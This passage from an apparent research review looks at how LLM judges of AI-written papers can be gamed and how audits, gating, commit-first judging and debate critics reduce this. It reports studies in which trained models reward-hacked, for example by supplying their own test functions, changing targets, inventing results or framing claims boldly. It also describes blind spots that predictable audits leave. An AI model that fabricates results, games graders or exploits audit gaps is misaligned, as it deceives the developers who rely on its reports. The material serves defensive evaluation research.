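The team tried two remedies on a set of 50 real submissions and 50 fabricated papers. In the first, each reviewer also had to classify the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote evidence. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. The acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the threshold of 7 and from 37% to 58% at the lower threshold.

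The team treats the rise in acceptance as a failure, but half of the papers were real and the totals don't separate them from the fabricated ones, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved. The result still shows that asking judges to be more suspicious doesn't by itself make their scores stricter.

The second remedy dropped the review and asked only for a verdict on fabrication.

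| Model and task | Fabricated papers caught | Real papers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, with a review | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, with a review | 0.0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better, but they would have the same handicap if they saw only the text.

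### Why a larger panel can make things worse

*BadScientist* also proves that if reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that their decision differs from the one their long-run average score would give falls exponentially as reviewers are added. The theorem covers only the noise term $\epsilon$ in the judge's score, not the bias term $B$, which all the reviewers may share.

If a fabricated paper's gains look impressive enough to lift its expected score above the acceptance threshold, adding reviewers makes a panel more likely to accept it. Suppose the paper would average 7.5 over many readings, the threshold is 7, and individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One reviewer would accept the paper about 69% of the time. A panel that averages independent scores would accept it about 81% of the time with three reviewers and 93% with nine.

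AI reviewers may not judge papers independently of each other. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and found that AI reviewers agree with each other too much. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than the same agreement among people who read the paper independently.

### Specific details without sources

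Judges of research reports can make the same mistake when they compare two texts. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested 19 judges on 331 sets of two, three or four reports that answered the same question. The reports in each set were similar in length and fairly similar in quality. Other language models applied detailed rubrics to determine the correct order, and annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them then checked it.

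The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9% accuracy. The best conventional reward model, which returns a score without written reasoning, reached 63.8%. These figures measure agreement with the rubric's ranking, and some of the rubrics mainly check which points a report covers, so a judge could do well on the benchmark without being able to tell whether the reports are true.

One question concerned neural networks that keep learning new tasks. The report that ranked higher under the rubric had 40 real references, and the other had none. Gemini chose the one without references. It acknowledged the decisive objection but still praised the report for specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction" and a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, "even if the specific citations are not real".

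The team examined 52 wrong judgments by hand and put four of them (7.7%) in this category. In 33 (63.5%), the judge had used criteria that weren't in the rubric. The 52 came from hand-selected hard cases, but an automatic classification of all the judges' errors gave similar percentages.

Judges also raised false alarms. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave the same correct box-office figure of 154.46 *yi* yuan, about \$2.1 billion. Two judges misread *yi*, which means a hundred million, as a billion and flagged the figure, but in only one of the two reports. One of them called the figure "clearly fabricated". A judge that doubts a figure from memory therefore has to look it up before acting on the doubt.

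The models were 24.8 points less accurate at picking the better report in a pair when they scored each report separately than when they compared the two side by side. When scoring separately, they gave 80 and 85 so often that many reports tied, and DeepSeek-V3 picked the better report in only 50.6% of pairs. But changing the order of the reports in side-by-side comparisons also moved accuracy by as much as 7 points.

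### The same paper in bolder words

Fabricated papers differ from sound ones in more than wording, so *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by using rewrites of the same papers. The study took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six levels of human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote every paper in twelve ways. Each rewrite strengthened or toned down one feature, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

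The table gives the average change in the overall score across all reviewers, rewriters and review prompts. For scale, the papers' average human ratings ranged from 1 to 8.5.

| Feature | Strengthened | Toned down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
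| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Elaborate vocabulary had almost no effect on the score. What mattered was how the paper described the quality of its results, its novelty and how widely it applied. For novelty and breadth, cautious wording lowered the score about twice as much as bold wording raised it. An agent would therefore lose more by describing its contribution modestly than it would gain by exaggerating slightly.

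The effects varied widely around these averages. In one combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt, emphasising the evidence raised the score by 0.93. In another, a more cautious claim of novelty lowered it by 0.73. Rewriting also tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, whether the new version was bolder or more cautious. Noise in the scores would produce this pattern anyway, because an unusually low score is likely to be higher on a second reading. The gap between bold and cautious versions was clearest among papers with middling scores, where decisions are often close.

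The rewrites did not necessarily keep a paper's content identical, because the rewriters could revise captions and tables and present numerical results differently. Automatic checks covered features such as citations, labels and code, but not the meaning of every sentence. Some rewrites may have changed a claim, and others may have made the paper clearer, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. That 0.59 is therefore probably not all bias. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* independently reports that asking a language model to rewrite a paper can significantly raise its AI review scores.

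More elaborate rewriting did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues had the rewriters strengthen all six features at once, Opus 4.8 produced substantial gains and GPT-5.5 almost none. Giving the rewriter a reviewer's comments did not help more consistently than a second pass without them.

A stricter review prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently reduce the effect of wording. The average gap from emphasizing the evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72. A lower average doesn't help in training or selection, because if every score falls by the same amount, best-of-n selection keeps the same draft and GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, produces the same training signal.

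GRPO rescales scores within each group of drafts, so even a small effect of framing can strongly influence training when the drafts differ in little else. If bolder framing is the only thing that reliably raises the score, training will reinforce it.

The choice of reviewer makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by an average of 0.29 to 0.37 points across the six kinds of toned-down rewrite, depending on the rewriter and prompt. GPT-5.5's average score stayed within 0.07 points of the original. Averaging can hide effects in opposite directions, but the results suggest that a developer can find a less sensitive judge by testing several.

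### Novelty is a claim about other papers

When a paper claims that its method is "the first" to do something, a reviewer can check whether the paper describes the method, but has to look at earlier work to check whether the method is new. The related-work section isn't enough, because the agent chose what to include in it.

A judge without search can compare a claim of novelty only with what it learned in training, so a method published later would look new. It may also fail to recognise an older method under a different name. Liu and colleagues, in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, cite Beel, Kan and Baumgart's evaluation of The AI Scientist, which found that the system classified established techniques as novel.

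Searching gives the judge evidence, and we can calculate how much. Suppose 40% of an agent's novelty claims are false, and a search finds the earlier work in 70% of those cases. It never mistakes unrelated work for a match. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is false is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.3}{0.4\times0.3+0.6} \approx 17\%.$$

If a second search with different terms is as likely to succeed as the first, even when the first has failed, two empty searches lower the chance that the novelty claim is false to about 6%. Reading only the text would leave that chance near 40%, unless false claims read differently from true ones. In practice, two searches of the same index tend to miss the same papers, so the second would help less.

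The judge first has to make the claim specific enough to search for. "A novel framework for reliable learning" could match hundreds of papers or none, whereas "the first method to estimate label noise without a clean validation set" names a problem, a technique and a condition. The judge can search for each of these, then read the closest papers to see whether any combines all three. It should report either the earlier passage that disproves the claim or the queries that found nothing.

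Judges may reward claims of novelty while overlooking actual novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* summarises two studies of how language models weigh novelty. Shin and colleagues found that language models pay less attention to novelty than human experts do and more to technical validity. In Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. If a judge that overlooks novelty also scores assertive wording more highly, an agent has a reason to describe familiar work boldly and little reason to attempt something new. The studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown both effects in one judge.

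### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

So far only the agent has adapted, but at a conference the reviewers can adapt too. Liu and colleagues model this in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* with two populations whose members copy whichever strategy works better. A share $x$ of authors do acceptance-oriented research, which aims at what reviewers reward, and the others do exploratory research. A share $y$ of reviews rely on quick signals of quality, and the others check carefully.

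The model assumes that acceptance-oriented work takes less effort and does better under quick review. In the illustrative version, acceptance is worth 1 to an author:

| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of acceptance under careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance under quick review | 65% | 45% |
| Author's payoff if all review is careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
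| Author's payoff if all review is quick | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The advantage of acceptance-oriented research is therefore $-0.1+0.4y$, which is positive once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. For reviewers, the advantage of quick review is $-0.2+0.4x$, because acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload and quick reviewing saves more time. It becomes positive when more than half of the authors are acceptance-oriented. The shares then change according to

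$$\dot x = x(1-x)(-0.1+0.4y), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(-0.2+0.4x).$$

The model predicts two stable outcomes. If both shares start below their thresholds, the community moves towards exploratory research and careful review. If both start above, it moves towards acceptance-oriented research and quick review. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on the exact starting shares and on how fast each group adapts.

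The number of accepted papers is the same in both outcomes, so a decline in scientific value would not show up in publication counts. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful-review outcome and 0.39 in the quick-review outcome. This 40% loss follows directly from the assumed 0.6. If the assumed value were 1.2, the quick-review outcome would be better, at 0.78.

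Two policies can reverse the decline. One uses extra reviewers so that careful reviews decide the outcome of more than 75% of submissions. The other pays careful reviewers more than 0.2 each per review period. Temporary support also works if it lasts until the new habits sustain themselves. When 80% of each group started with the undesirable practice, a payment of 0.3 had to last about 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to months or years. Faster production works against both groups. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit twice as many papers, their strategy is more rewarding even when every review is careful.

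Liu and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so none of these thresholds is an estimate for a real conference. Their result also depends on each group strengthening the other's incentive. The trap disappears if quick review does not reward acceptance-oriented work, or if the extra papers do not push reviewers towards quick review.

The author's side of the model is more relevant to a developer, because a frozen LLM judge's reviews don't get less careful as its workload grows. The developer chooses how many papers get a correctness check and what happens to those that fail. The 75% figure assumes that acceptance-oriented papers still pass careful review 45% of the time. If they passed only 10% of the time, carefully reviewing just over 40% of submissions would be enough to make exploratory research the better strategy.

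### Gate the score instead of averaging in the finding

A gate makes careful review consequential by separating confirmed faults from the score. Let $S$ be the average score, and let $G$ be 0 if a correctness check has confirmed a serious integrity fault and 1 otherwise. The final score is

$$S_{\text{final}} = G\,S.$$

Suppose a developer has two drafts and will keep the better one if it scores at least 6.5. The first reports a large gain that the agent invented, and the second reports a small, real gain. Two reviewers are impressed by the first draft and give it 8. The third notices that the gain doesn't match the logs and lowers its score to 5.

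| | Reviewer scores | Average | Check against the logs | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented large gain | 8, 8, 5 | 7.0 | Contradicted | 0 |
| Real small gain | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | Confirmed | 6.7 |

Averaging keeps the fabricated draft, even though one reviewer found the problem and lowered its score. The gate keeps the sound one.

The developer could instead give integrity its own mark and a larger weight in the average, but that weight would have to grow as the agent's other marks improve. Suppose a fabricated paper gets 2 for integrity and is rejected only if its average is below 7. If its other marks average 8, integrity needs more than about 17% of the total weight for the paper to be rejected. If training raises the other marks to 10, it needs more than 37.5%. A gate works in both cases because higher marks elsewhere can't make up for the lost points.

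The gate should respond to a confirmed finding, not a reviewer's suspicion. In *BadScientist*, o3 as a reviewer caught 81.6% of fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of real ones. If one paper in ten were fabricated, about five in six of o3's flags would be wrong. Letting any panel member close the gate makes this worse, because each reviewer adds false alarms.

A flag should therefore lead to a check of the specific claim, such as comparing a number with the logs or looking up a reference. Until that check is done, the paper should be neither accepted nor recorded as fabricated. *BadScientist* recommends a similar rule for conferences, which couldn't accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrode the flag. Authors would keep the presumption of innocence and a right of appeal.

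Only some false statements should fail a paper outright. If a search finds an earlier publication of the method, the paper should lose its credit for novelty, but its experiments may still be sound and useful. A reference with the wrong year needs only a correction. An invented main result should fail the paper, because the other marks mostly measure how well the paper presents that result.

In training, a gate also removes the reward for making a fabricated paper more persuasive, since every version the check catches scores 0. But if all the drafts in a group fail, GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. A developer may then have to start with easier questions, or give a small reward for an honest report that the experiment failed.

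The gate doesn't stop framing from affecting the scores of papers that pass it. To measure this effect, a developer can write bold and cautious versions of a few sound papers, as Li and colleagues did, and have the judge score both. If the score gap between versions is larger than the usual gap between competing drafts, the judge's ranking of honest drafts depends mostly on how boldly the agent wrote them.

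## Spending a limited checking budget

A gate works only if somebody has checked the paper, and few developers can check every claim. Chen and colleagues found about 48 numerical results in an average AI-written paper, and a training run can produce more than 100,000 outputs. Developers therefore have to decide which claims to check and how much reward an agent should lose when a claim fails a check.

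### What a random sample finds

Suppose a paper has 40 references, four of them fabricated, and the judge checks ten at random. It misses all four only if its ten all come from the 36 real ones, so the probability of finding at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 70\%.$$

If the judge recognises a fabricated reference only 80% of the time, this falls to about 60%.

Isolated faults are much harder to find. If only one of the 40 references is fabricated, a judge who checks ten will find it 25% of the time, and would have to check 38 to reach 95%. With four fabricated references, 21 checks are enough. Zhao and colleagues found that bad references are spread thinly across papers, so isolated faults are probably the usual case. If a paper's conclusion depends on one reference, the judge should always check that one and sample from the rest.

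Spreading the checks across papers also helps. With 40 checks for four papers of 40 references each, a judge could examine every reference in one paper or ten in each. If every paper contains four fabricated references, the judge catches 25% of the papers with the first plan and about 70% with the second. If every paper contains only one, the judge catches 25% with either plan. Once the judge finds a fault, it can check the rest of that paper.

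A judge can often look up every reference in the bibliography, so sampling is more useful for slow checks, such as reading the cited passage or tracing a number to the logs.

### When audits make fabrication unprofitable

Audits also change what the agent learns to write. Suppose an unsupported claim raises the score by $g$, and the judge audits a paper with probability $p$. An audit catches the claim with probability $d$, wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$, and takes away $L$ points when it flags something. The unsupported claim gains $g-pdL$ on average, while honest work loses $pfL$. Honest work therefore does better when

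$$p(d-f)L>g.$$

The table shows how often the judge must audit if $g=0.2$. If a paper would have scored 0.8, a penalty of 0.8 reduces its score to zero, and a penalty of 1.8 reduces it to −1.

| Claims caught, $d$ | Honest work flagged, $f$ | Penalty, $L$ | Audits needed, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.8 | more than 31% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.8 | more than 36% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.8 | more than 14% |
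| 78% | 30% | 0.8 | more than 52% |

The last row uses the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for an auditor with access to code and logs. False alarms increase the amount of checking needed for deterrence because they also punish the agent for honest work.

Audits work by changing the average reward, so the agent doesn't need to know about them. In the first row, with $\beta=0.1$, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of an unsupported claim by 7.4 without audits, by 1 at the 31% threshold, and by 0.3 if the judge audits half the papers. Auditing just above the threshold stops unsupported claims from becoming more common but removes few of them.

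A larger penalty can keep the average loss for an unsupported claim the same with fewer audits, but each batch of outputs then gives a less reliable training signal. At the thresholds in the first and third rows, the agent loses an average of 0.2 points per unsupported claim. The standard deviation of that loss is 0.35 with the smaller penalty and 0.57 with the larger one, because the agent loses more points less often.

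Very rare audits can work if their consequences are severe. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 labs in which the most productive were the most likely to produce new labs with similar habits. Without audits, careless work took over in 99.8% of simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations.

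In the work by Barnett and colleagues, each audit examined a lab's whole record and closed the lab if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. They also assumed that the audited lab and related labs would then take more care, and most of the benefit came from the related labs. So an audit rate of 2% would probably be far too low for a judge that only deducts points from one paper.

### Partial audits during training

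Two studies have tested partial audits in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) first proves that some outside check is necessary. If an automatic verifier accepts wrong answers as well as right ones, its record of acceptances can't distinguish the two, however long training runs.

They then trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, the team audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the errors they found to steer training away from similar ones. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing every accepted answer. However, the task was very simple and the audits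 were always right.

Random audits did worse in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of three and four billion parameters on two kinds of programming task. On LeetCode problems, a model could cheat by supplying its own test function. In Countdown-Code, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic, it could change the target. About a quarter of the answers were cheats when the experiments began, and a reliable second check could identify them.

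The table compares $g$, the extra reward for cheating instead of failing, with the average penalty $pL$.

| Task and audits | $g$ | $pL$ | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, none | 3 | 0 | 53% |
| LeetCode, a random third of passing answers | 3 | 2 | 46% to 56% |
| LeetCode, all passing answers, caught cheats scored as failures | 3 | 3 | 1% to 21% |
| LeetCode, a targeted third of passing answers | 3 | 2 | near 0% |
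| Countdown-Code, 28% of passing answers, in random groups | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Countdown-Code, a random 28%, larger penalty | 1 | 2 | under 1% |

The deterrence inequality correctly predicts the results for random audits. Cheating persisted where the average penalty was smaller than the gain and almost disappeared where the penalty was larger. The third row is at the threshold, and its results varied widely between runs.

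Targeted audits succeeded with too small an average penalty because GRPO doesn't reinforce all cheats equally. If $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass and all the failures score the same, a passing answer's advantage (its score after GRPO's rescaling) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

When only one answer in a group of 16 passes, it receives reinforcement of 3.75, compared with 0.25 for each passing answer when 15 pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first, where each audit could cancel the most reinforcement. Early in training, those audits also found cheats 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 46% for audits of randomly chosen groups.

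A judge of research papers could similarly start by checking drafts that score far above the others on the same question. That would extend the method beyond the evidence, which covers small models, 40 training steps and code that either passes or fails.

### The cost of noise

The larger random penalty in Countdown-Code stopped the cheating, but it left the models 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new problems than targeted audits did. Another random scheme caused a similar loss. Auditing every answer gives the same update on average as random auditing, but its accuracy stayed within about two points of that of targeted audits. The team therefore attributes the loss to the randomness of the audits and how they were allocated.

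GRPO's usual rescaling also limits how much a larger penalty can compensate for rare audits. In a group of 16, one enormous penalty can lower the penalized answer's advantage only to −3.75. Every other answer gets about +0.25, including any cheats that escaped the audit. When Li and colleagues cut the LeetCode checking budget to 10% and used a much heavier penalty, cheating fell to about 2% but later rose above 40%.

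### Audits that the agent can't anticipate

If audits are predictable, good behaviour may occur only when one is due. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied places in the United States where regulators monitored air quality on a fixed schedule, one day in six. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on unmonitored days.

A model in training can adapt to a pattern in the audits without knowing that audits exist. If the judge audits only the main results table, training penalises invented numbers there but not in the appendix. The judge should therefore draw its sample after the agent finishes the paper and ensure that every kind of claim, including descriptions of data and methods, has some chance of being checked. Moya and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover answers with no chance of an audit.

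Consistent errors can be more harmful than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifiers that always give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Different errors of this kind could delay training, stall it or make it collapse.

Targeted audits can create a blind spot. In one set of LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues gave cheating answers caught by an audit the same score as ordinary failures. Cheating spread until over 80% of it was in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed, so auditing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than choosing groups at random. Developers can reduce this risk by auditing some groups more often while giving every group a minimum chance of being audited. In one Countdown-Code run with a 10% minimum, this recovered most of the accuracy that uniform random audits had lost.

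The judge can also reuse what each audit finds. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, turns each fault into a test and runs it on the other submissions. Writing a test takes more work than rerunning it, so the total work depends mostly on the number of different faults. A judge of papers could do the same with a faulty script or an invented reference that appears in several drafts.

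### Committing to an answer first

When a problem has a definite answer, the judge can sometimes check a submission by first solving the problem itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a four-billion-parameter model that answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. The judge didn't see the correct solutions, and training favoured the answers it accepted.

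After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy had stayed at 0.20. The gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't grow when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct solutions.

Telling the judge to recompute each answer barely helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The submission was visible in both cases. That test covered only 128 problems, so 1.2% is probably a single answer. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each one without seeing the submission accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

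Zhou also used this blind judge as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented the inflated scores, but the model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between a judge's pass rate and true accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $u$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $v$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Its pass rate is

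$$P=a(1-v)+(1-a)u.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$P-a=(1-a)u-av\le 1-a,$$

because $u$ can't exceed 1 and $v$ can't be negative. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on one test set was 84% and the gap was 0.09, below the limit of 0.16. The limit holds for any judge, but it doesn't tell us whether training will approach it.

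A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems that the agent gets wrong, then $u\le 1-s$. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The recomputing judge's 71.9% was far above this, so the submission must have influenced its answers.

These results depend on narrow conditions. Each problem had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter judge chose the best of 16 programs, and committing to its own solution first reduced the gap only from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, committing first increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

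### Why more judges add little

A developer might instead use several judges and accept an answer only if all of them do. Zhou tried this with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When the answers came from a model trained against the Qwen judge alone, the ensemble still accepted 55% of the wrong ones in one run and an average of 65% over three runs.

Shared mistakes explain only part of this. The larger problem was how many wrong answers each judge accepted on its own. In the run with the 55% figure, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, about 47% of the wrong answers would still have passed all three. When Zhou used the ensemble itself as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had no part in the reward also came to accept a larger share of wrong answers.

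Judges share many mistakes even when nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, that is 2.18, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

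*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten other judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Rewarding judges for agreeing with each other doesn't replace checking either. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two ways to reward students who grade each other's work while an instructor spot-checks some of it. For unchecked graders, one method rewards agreement with their peers and the other gives a constant reward. The paper concludes that rewarding agreement gives worse results. A developer with money for nine opinions would probably do better to buy one and spend the rest on access to code, data or sources.

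### When the judge gets the answer wrong

Committing first makes judging vulnerable to gaps in the judge's own competence. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs in repeated rounds. Visible tests and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the programs, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

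In one task, programs had to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, no such programs remained in either run.

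On another task, reading durations from text, the same change raised the number of high-scoring wrong programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the final programs were exactly as accurate as that solution.

Developers can test for this with little effort by having the judge solve similar problems and marking its answers against hidden checks. Opus solved the ranges task in only one of three attempts, so luck may have contributed to its perfect result there. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times. Neither model solved the durations task. A model that is stronger in general may not be the better judge for a particular task.

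The study covers four small tasks, only two of which left room for inflated scores. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Gozel examined the default settings of eight evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 relevant judge configurations has the judge commit to an answer before seeing the submission. Nine ask the judge to work out the answer with the submission in view, an approach that barely helped in Zhou's study.

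### Blind checks on research papers

Recomputing a table from raw data is the closest equivalent in research. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a system that removes the numbers and significance stars from a social-science results table. An agent then writes new code from the paper's description of its methods, runs it on the original data and fills in the blanks. The system compares the two tables only after the agent has finished, and then looks for reasons why they differ.

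*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses a weaker form of blinding. The agent writes its own code and can read the whole paper, but is told not to copy any reported statistic. Zhou's results suggest that removing the numbers is safer, because an agent that knows the published result can keep adjusting its analysis until the two match.

A failure to reproduce a result may only mean that the paper describes its methods vaguely, and a reproduced result can still depend on a debatable choice. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry. Their system flagged potentially consequential analytical choices in 9.5% of the findings it fully reproduced.

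A judge can check a citation in a similar way. Suppose a paper cites an earlier study as having "halved the error rate by pre-training". Another model turns this claim into a question, such as "What effect did pre-training have on the error rate?" The question must not reveal the claimed size or direction of the effect. The judge predicts the answer from the cited paper's abstract or finds it in the full text, and writes it down before reading the claim. This adapts Zhou's method, and a developer should test it on citations with known faults before using it as a reward.

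For some claims, the judge can't work out the right answer in advance. It can't recompute a laboratory result without the raw data, or derive the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. Whether a question is important, or which of two reasonable interpretations is better, may have no single right answer.

For such claims, Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead. For example, it could read only the question and the methods, write down which control results would undermine the conclusion, and then read the results. The agent's framing could then no longer influence the standard. The judge could still choose a poor standard, though, and may need a critic to point out what it has missed.

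## Adding an opposing critic to the training reward

A fixed critic has blind spots, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Debate training therefore trains the critic too. A generator model writes an answer, the critic argues against it, and the judge reads both before deciding. The best evidence for this method comes from mathematics, where the text of a wrong solution contains everything needed to refute it, but much of the evidence against a false research paper is outside the paper.

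### How the payments work

The generator's reward $r$ is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1-r$, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Suppose a wrong answer would win six of the judge's eight votes without a critic. A critic that adds nothing useful earns 0.25, while one that points out the error and leaves the generator with only one vote earns 0.875. If all eight votes would have gone against the answer anyway, a good objection adds nothing to the critic's reward. The critic therefore gains most by finding errors that the judge would miss, which are the ones a generator can exploit.

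However, a critic earns the same reward if it uses a false objection to talk the judge out of accepting a correct answer. Debate training, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on true objections being easier to defend than false ones.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested an earlier version of this approach on reading comprehension. The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. That setup can show whether debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but not whether it teaches a model to write better answers.

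### A trained critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the full method at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME, a US mathematics competition. The model served as both generator and critic, with different prompts. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

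The judge saw the solution and critique but neither side's private reasoning. It voted eight times on each answer. The team used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that used it as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
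| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

To see whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the judge's verdicts are all correct and 0 when they carry no information. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share $p$ of all answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the coefficient is

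$$(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.49. If the generator becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the share it accepts rises from 80% to 95%, but the coefficient falls to 0.15.

In the DeepMind runs, the coefficient fell steadily as the reward rose with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The added stability matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

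The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, and there was only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator. The generator was under less pressure at each step as a result, which may explain some of the delay in hacking and perhaps some of the higher peak. Running the judge alone at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of the critic from the effect of slower training.

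### What the generator and critic learned

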